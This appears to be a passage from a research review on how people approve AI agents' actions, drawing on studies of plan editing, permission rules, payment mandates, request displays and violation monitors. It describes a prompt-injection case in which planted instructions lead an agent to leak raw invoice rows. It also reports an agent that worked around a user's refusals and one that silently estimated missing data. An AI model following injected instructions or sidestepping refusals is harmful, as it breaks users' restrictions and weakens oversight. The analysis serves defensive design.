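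Editing made a good plan worse in the alarm-clock task. Accuracy was 95% and 89% in the two groups that had to accept the plan, and 75% and 82% in the two that could change it.

The plan for a trip to Japan was right, but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the instructions. Accuracy was 3% to 6% when the agent worked unsupervised and 22% to 23% when people supervised the actions. Approving the plan could not have prevented this mistake, because the agent made it only after seeing the available itineraries.

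Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome. For the three tasks with flawed plans, between 3% and 27% of participants correctly judged the plan, depending on the task and group. Most of the others trusted a plan that would fail. One participant "mostly left the default plans" because they looked fine. Being involved in both stages was more demanding, and people who edited plans felt less confident about them.

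The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old OpenAI model, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. The currency flaw was also specific to the system, since people had to remember that each main step allowed only one action to spot it. A wrong date in a travel plan should be easier to see. But the tendency to trust a plausible plan is probably still relevant, because newer models write more convincing plans.

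The Claude Code figures are consistent with this, because programmers judge plans for projects they know, while He and colleagues gave people unfamiliar tasks and a plan format they had just learned. The experiment still suggests that a user's approval is weak evidence that a plan is correct, and that approving a plan should not replace a request for confirmation before a payment.

### Plans that change during the run

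A plan can also become outdated soon after the user accepts it. Mozannar and colleagues report that Magentic-UI made a new plan in 52.9% of tasks on a benchmark of puzzle-like web pages. That rate is unusually high because the agent kept trying until it succeeded, but unexpected things also happen during ordinary tasks, such as a flight selling out.

Magentic-UI uses two kinds of approval. The user first edits and accepts a plan written as a list of ordinary sentences, and must approve any new plan the agent later needs. The agent still asks permission before certain actions after the plan is accepted. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent asks before any action in the "always" group, such as uploading a file, and a model decides whether to ask about actions in the "possibly" group, such as clicking a button.

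In the twelve-person study with the tuna recipes, seven participants mentioned editing the plan before it ran, mostly to add their own preferences. Ten changed something while the agent was working. Four supported having the agent ask before a payment, but six thought it didn't need approval to add an item to a shopping cart.

Three participants found it excessive to request a change and then have to approve the new plan. A designer could treat the user's own change as approved if the new plan changes nothing else. If a user asks for a later flight and the agent also switches to a more expensive hotel, the hotel needs approval.

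*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) goes further and lets planning continue throughout the task. Cocoa is a document editor for researchers in which an agent proposes a plan for, say, a literature search. The user can edit each step, correct its result or choose to do the step themselves. The agent stops and waits when it reaches a step assigned to the user, so assigning the steps also places the checkpoints. If a change makes later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them.

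Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and a chatbot built on the same agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against the chatbot's 3, and about as easy to use, but they rated its results as no more useful. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15. In a week-long trial, seven of them kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab, often steps that called for judgement.

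Some participants preferred to let the whole plan run and revise it afterwards. That works for a literature search, where Feng and colleagues let people correct one step and rerun the rest. It would also work for the trip up to step 7. From step 8 onwards, undoing a step means recovering money or information that has already left the user's control.

### What happened when people set their own rules

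Standing rules apply to whatever the agent does, so they still hold when its plan changes. In August 2026, Yan tested whether such rules protect people better than approving each action does.

The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

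One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer, which allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

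| | Approved every action | Automatic reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules cut the number of requests by 40% but gave weaker protection. After adjustment for the actions and their order, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automatic reviewer, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. They saved 13 seconds, which could easily be due to chance.

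The protection was weak mainly because people seldom used the rules to allow or block actions outright. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. Users were asked about the other 199 and approved 133, which made up 90% of the overreach actions that ran.

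It isn't clear why these participants approved more, because Yan did not ask for their reasons. People who are strict about private messages may have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the requests about them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even with every action blocked by a "never" rule counted as a refusal, 60% of the overreaching actions ran, compared with 40% when people were asked about each action. Perhaps people who had set rules assumed that any request they received complied with them.

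Some approvals contradicted what the same people had said earlier. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the simulated day that the agent should never do something similar, but then set the rule to "ask". When the agent asked, participants approved 24 of the 56 actions. A "never" rule would have blocked those 24.

But choosing "never" for everything would have blocked six of the eleven actions the tasks required, including the airport ride, along with all seven cases of overreach. Only the rule on private information could have blocked overreach without blocking anything useful, and 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" even there. That was reasonable, because they did not know in advance which actions would come up.

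### How far to trust Yan's result

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was smaller. Only 16 of its 35 members were assigned at random. Without the later recruits, the rules group still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved every action, with an interval of 9.8 to 40.2 points. The extra recruits therefore didn't create the difference, although 16 people is a small group.

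Approving overreach is also not always a mistake. Even among people asked to approve every action, 88% accepted an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have welcomed it. Without that call, the approval rates fall to 32% for people asked to approve every action, 40% for those with the automatic reviewer and 61% for those with their own rules, so the gap remains. No real money or messages were at stake, though. The session also took only about 11 minutes, and people who use their rules for months might learn to write better ones.

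Yan suggests offering narrower rules. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the product could propose an "allow" rule for that person and still ask about everyone else. The user would have to confirm the rule, which partly answers Salerno and colleagues' warning that products shouldn't treat approvals given out of fatigue as preferences. For reversible actions, Yan proposes replacing the question with a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

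### How a group can hide a bad item

Permissions that start out reasonable tend to grow. Wang and colleagues note that each "always allow" click and session-wide approval widens what an agent may do, and that the products they examined had no principled way to narrow it again. In June 2026, the share of Claude Code users with their own rules allowing shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A permission that expires with the task avoids this build-up, but the agent has to ask again next time.

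Even a narrow group can contain one bad item among several good ones. If the user can only accept or refuse the whole group, they may approve a hotel they don't want in order to get the flight, or refuse everything and lose a good fare. Letting them answer each item separately can avoid this. Four of the twelve participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted a third option besides approving and refusing, which suggests that yes-or-no requests are too restrictive.

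The user may also fail to notice the bad item. Let $q_s$ be the probability that they notice an unwanted action in a separate request and $q_g$ the probability that they notice it in a group. Taking the action out of the group adds one interruption, which costs $h$. This is worthwhile if

$$p\,(q_s - q_g)\,L > h$$

where $p$ is again the probability that the action is unwanted and $L$ the loss if it goes ahead. A 60-second interruption costs about 67 cents. If $p$ is 0.5% and grouping lowers the chance of noticing by 10 percentage points, an action deserves its own request when the possible loss exceeds about 1,333 dollars. The 400-dollar flight can stay in the group, and a 2,000-dollar transfer should come out. If grouping lowers the chance by 50 points, the threshold is about 267 dollars, and the flight should come out too.

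No experiment seems to have measured how much harder it is to spot a bad item in a group than on its own. It might even be easier, because separate requests cause approval fatigue. The closest evidence comes from remarks by Magentic-UI's users. Two wanted the agent to ask several questions in one interruption instead of spreading them out. Five complained about wordy plans that packed several ideas into one step. In He and colleagues' currency task, too, most people left two transactions in a single step.

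These observations are compatible, because people may want fewer interruptions but still need each decision to be distinct. The measure of user attention demand described earlier depends on the number of questions and how readable they are, so combining four questions into one would nearly always lower it, even if the user then gave a worse answer. In a safer design, the agent asks once but lists the flight, the hotel, the passport details and the email as four items.

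### Advance and final approval in payment standards

Designers of payment systems have had to decide how specific an approval must be. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google has donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association, supports approval both in advance and at the final purchase.

According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees the finished checkout and approves that exact purchase and payment, as with the staged request in the trip. A user who will be away instead approves a set of limits, and the agent may later make a purchase that satisfies them. Google gives the example of an agent that buys tickets for a limited run the moment they go on sale. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, calls the advance approval an "open" mandate, which sets goals and limits such as a budget. A "closed" mandate authorises one finalised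 purchase.

Several of the protocol's rules address the risks of grouping. The advance approval should expire as soon as the task allows. The agent may not present another approval until the last one has been rejected, so that it can't make several purchases under one approval. Ordinary software, not a language model, must show the user what they are approving and check the purchase against the limits.

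The checks cover only the limits that someone has set. A ticket for the 9th could pass a check on price and airline if nobody had specified the date. Developers can add new types of limit to AP2, but the user still has to think of the right ones. It is therefore safer for the user to approve the finished purchase whenever the agent can wait for an answer. The rules may also change, because the FIDO Alliance plans to develop the protocol further in its payments working group.

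### When to split a group or ask again

The same reasoning leads to rules for requests of any kind. The agent should split a group before asking if:

- one item could do far more harm than the others;
- the user might want some items and not others, and the request doesn't let them answer separately;
- the agent doesn't yet know something that would affect the answer, such as the price, and the user hasn't set a limit for it.

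After the user has approved a group, the agent should ask again if:

- the recipient, website, date or amount of a lasting action falls outside what they approved;
- a new plan adds a lasting action;
- the approval has expired, or the reason for it has changed, for example because the host has moved the meeting;
- one action has failed and the others may no longer make sense without it.

The agent doesn't need to ask again when it repeats a search, reloads a page or makes exactly the change the user has just requested.

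Suppose the user approves up to 400 dollars for a 380-dollar flight. If the fare has risen to 395 dollars by the time the agent pays, it can go ahead. At 430 dollars it has to ask again, but only about the flight. Meanwhile it should hold the email to the host, because the flight details would be wrong if the user chose another flight. It can still book the hotel if cancellation is free.

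## What the request must show the user

If a request shows only the next action, a user can read it carefully and still approve something they had forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

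The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would still break the user's restriction because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the action itself.

The same problem can arise without an attacker, as when a payment request for the trip leaves out the wrong travel date.

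Many current requests show the user very little. Wang and colleagues found that some products display "Allow this action?" with no context, while others show the raw text of a command. The most informative displays, such as line-by-line comparisons of changed files, appear with file edits and plans, not with the single commands that make up most requests.

A full log of the agent's steps has the opposite problem. It shows that the agent copied the invoice rows, but the user has to find that entry and connect it to the email. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% of practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Even so, 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. A log is useful for working out later what went wrong, but it is poorly suited to a user who has to make an immediate decision.

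### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a request matters. They divided 80 volunteers evenly among four interfaces. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, for 960 decisions in all. Half of the requests broke a restriction. The tasks involved email, shared documents and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Median decision time |
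|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing people the summary instead of the short description led them to refuse about 31 percentage points more of the unsafe requests and about 6 points more of the good ones. So most of the improvement came from people better distinguishing unsafe requests from good ones, although some may have come from refusing more often.

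About three quarters of the drop in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The rest came from organising it, and that part is uncertain. After adjustment for task type, task length and request order, the summary lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the summary may be no safer than the log. It was probably about 5 seconds quicker, and participants found the two about equally demanding.

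The summary didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display. If an agent copies figures into a spreadsheet, turns them into a chart and pastes the chart into a report, one sentence may not be enough to explain the connection. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for these cases but haven't tested either.

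The benefit of showing the restriction may be smaller in real use. Only the last two interfaces displayed it, and the participants hadn't set it themselves. Someone who wrote "summary totals only" an hour ago might remember it without help.

The approval rates probably won't carry over either. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to watch for problems. Even with the short description, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, who each saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones.

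### The request before and after

The summary restates the user's restriction, binds the approval to the exact action, states the combined effect, and links each claim to its evidence. The next table applies these four principles to report.csv, with wording adapted from the study.

| | Bare request | Fuller request |
|---|---|---|
| The user's restriction | Missing | "Send the external auditor summary totals only" |
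| The exact action | Send report.csv to the auditor | Email report.csv, as saved at 14:05, to the auditor's full address |
| The combined effect | Missing | The agent built report.csv from raw invoice rows. This email would give the file to the auditor. |
| The evidence | Missing | Step 3: selected raw rows. Step 4: wrote report.csv. (Both open the original record.) |

Hossain and colleagues tested the four principles together, so the study can't show which of them matters most.

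If the confirmation request quotes the user's restriction, the user can compare it with the proposed action on the screen instead of relying on memory. When an agent is booking a trip, for example, the request could show "fly out on the 4th" directly above a ticket for the 9th.

The details of the action should come from the software that will carry it out, because the agent's description may be wrong or may repeat an attacker's wording. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets a similar rule for harnesses, the programs that turn a model's replies into actions. The harness should show its own warning before the agent's explanation, since an agent can give a reassuring reason for a dangerous command. It should also make hidden characters visible and give every request its own number, so that a late click can't approve a request other than the one the user read.

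The approval must apply to that action and no other. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that stores the complete call while the request is pending and runs the stored version after approval. This stops the agent from changing the recipient in the meantime. But if the call includes only the file's name, report.csv, the agent could still change its contents, so the system should also store a copy of the file, or ask again if the file has changed.

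The statement of the combined effect describes what would happen and leaves the user to judge whether it is a violation. The wording needs care because "built from raw invoice rows" could make an acceptable file look suspicious. A file that contains only totals is also built from those rows. If the user could open the file from the request, they could check whether it contains only totals.

Links to the evidence let a doubtful user check a claim without reading the whole log. The request should also mark any part of a file whose source the software can't identify.

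### When a better display only makes people more confident

Links and summaries don't guarantee better decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants used the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. This was the most common fault, and only three of the participants noticed it.

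In the second study, participants recognised between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers. They did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, better with a text with citations, and best with a checklist of the task's requirements together with a list of the agent's assumptions. The checklist also took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each display came with different questions, so the ranking is only suggestive.

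For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared this new display with a version of the original.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from their no longer rejecting right answers. They therefore caught no more errors with the new display, and they felt surer about the ones they missed. With so few participants, the differences in time and confidence are rough estimates.

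One likely cause is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks added to the false confidence.

Hossain and colleagues' summary uses recorded events instead and shows no ticks or verdicts. Participants' confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with this summary than with the log. But every summary in the study was correct, so how people would respond to a wrong one is still unknown. The researchers say this needs to be tested next.

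### Where the summary comes from

In a real product, software has to work out the combined effect. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each of the agent's actions and, when the agent writes a file, attaches the history of everything that went into it. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restriction and returns one of three results: allowed, violation or unknown.

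It was tested at 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction. It recognised 107 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. At 120 matching points where the action was allowed, it raised 5 false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It recognised 95% of the local violations and 86% of the cumulative ones.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. With two small language models as agents, blocking both violations and unknowns reduced runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

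Even with the best display, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, which raises the question of whether a person should review such actions at all. When an action clearly violates a restriction the user has already stated, blocking it seems better than asking. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to the user and naming the missing evidence. In their test, that would have meant 8 questions at 240 points.

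Blocking depends on a complete record, though. When the monitor had access to only some of the agent's actions, it found 64% of the cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown case reduced completion of legitimate tasks to 77%. Blocking also can't replace consent where the user hasn't stated a preference, such as whether a particular flight is worth $400.

A system can run a command on files and show the user its effects before they become final. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts or discards them. The user sees which files the agent has added, changed, renamed or deleted, instead of a command that might do any of these. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other 3, the changes stayed on hold, so the user could still reject them. Discarding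 changes can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

### Undoing, changing, refusing and not answering

A request also needs to tell the user whether they can undo the action, what they can do besides approve it, and what happens if they don't answer, though there is less evidence for these parts.

| Part of the request | Example for the trip | What has been tested |
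|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | One checked bag, no flights before 8 a.m. | Part of the new display in the third Magentic-UI study, which caught no more errors |
| Whether the user can undo it | The ticket is non-refundable, and hotel cancellation is free until the 2nd | No user test of showing this |
| A way to change it | Choose a later flight | One small study of an agent that offers choices |
| A way to rule out an approach | Don't use other booking sites either | No user test |
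| What happens without an answer | The agent waits, and the fare expires at noon | Software tests only |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends marking an action green, yellow or red to show how easily the user can undo it. Salerno and colleagues suggest also naming the recovery method, such as a backup. Naming the method is more useful than a colour because the user can judge whether the backup is recent enough.

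Some evidence suggests that people care about this information. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used OpenClaw, demand for confirmation was no higher for the highest-stakes task than for low-stakes ones, but it was higher for a task with an irreversible action that other people would see. The tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of visibility to others.

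Most products let users approve or refuse an action, and they often remember the answer. Wang and colleagues found few that let users edit the action before approving it. When only one detail is wrong, editing spares the user from refusing the action and explaining why. The closest test of this is *Morae* (2025), in which ten people used an agent that paused to offer choices when it found several options. They completed 5.5 tasks on average, compared with 3.9 using OpenAI's Operator, but took longer. The agents may have differed in other ways, and choosing between options is a different task from spotting a harmful action.

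Refusal can be ambiguous too. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. A request could therefore offer two ways to refuse, one that blocks only this action and one that blocks any action with the same purpose. For example, a user who refuses to let the agent open a password file may also want to stop it from finding the password elsewhere.

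The agent should never treat a user's silence as approval. Joshi compares refusing automatically after a time limit, waiting indefinitely, and waiting with one reminder. Of the five harnesses Joshi tested for this, four wait indefinitely. That is safe but can leave a task stuck overnight, so a reminder seems worth adding. If nobody is there to answer, as in a scheduled run, Joshi recommends refusing at once and recording why.

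Joshi considers one-tap approval on every device too easy, and describes a safer option that lets the user refuse a request from a notification on a locked device but not approve it. Joshi also recommends that tapping "always allow" on a phone approve only the current request, because the user can't read there what the permission would cover.

### Why informative requests have to be few

The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the summary and 16.3 seconds with the short description. A user who answers 50 requests a day would spend about 28 minutes on them instead of 14. Few people would keep that up, and those who started to skim would lose the benefit of the extra information.

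Longer requests can take less of the user's time overall if the agent asks less often. For the trip, answering twelve short requests would take about 196 seconds, and answering two informative ones would take about 66. If each request also interrupts other work for 60 seconds, the totals are about 15 minutes and 3 minutes. With the interruption included, each informative request takes only 22% more of the user's time than a short one.

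The rule for when to ask can also identify which steps warrant the longer request. At the study's rates, the summary raises the chance of stopping an unwanted action by 31 percentage points. The extra 17 seconds cost about 19 cents at $40 an hour. If each wrongly refused action costs $5 to sort out, the extra refusals add about 29 cents. For an action with a 0.5% chance of being unwanted, the longer request is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds about $310.

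By that measure, the 400-dollar flight only just qualifies, a 2,000-dollar transfer clearly does, and a 35-dollar ride to the airport doesn't. The threshold would be higher if people ordinarily read less closely than the volunteers did. If the gain were half as large, the threshold would double to about 620 dollars.

The design of the request also partly determines how many correctness checks a task can have, because slower checks should be spaced further apart. The earlier calculations allowed 10 seconds to confirm the work so far, but participants in the third Magentic-UI study took nearly four minutes on average to judge a finished run. If a midway check took that long, the best interval in the 318-step professional tasks would grow from about 22 steps to about 100, leaving room for about three checks. If the display let people judge the work accurately in one minute, the best interval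 would be about 54 steps.
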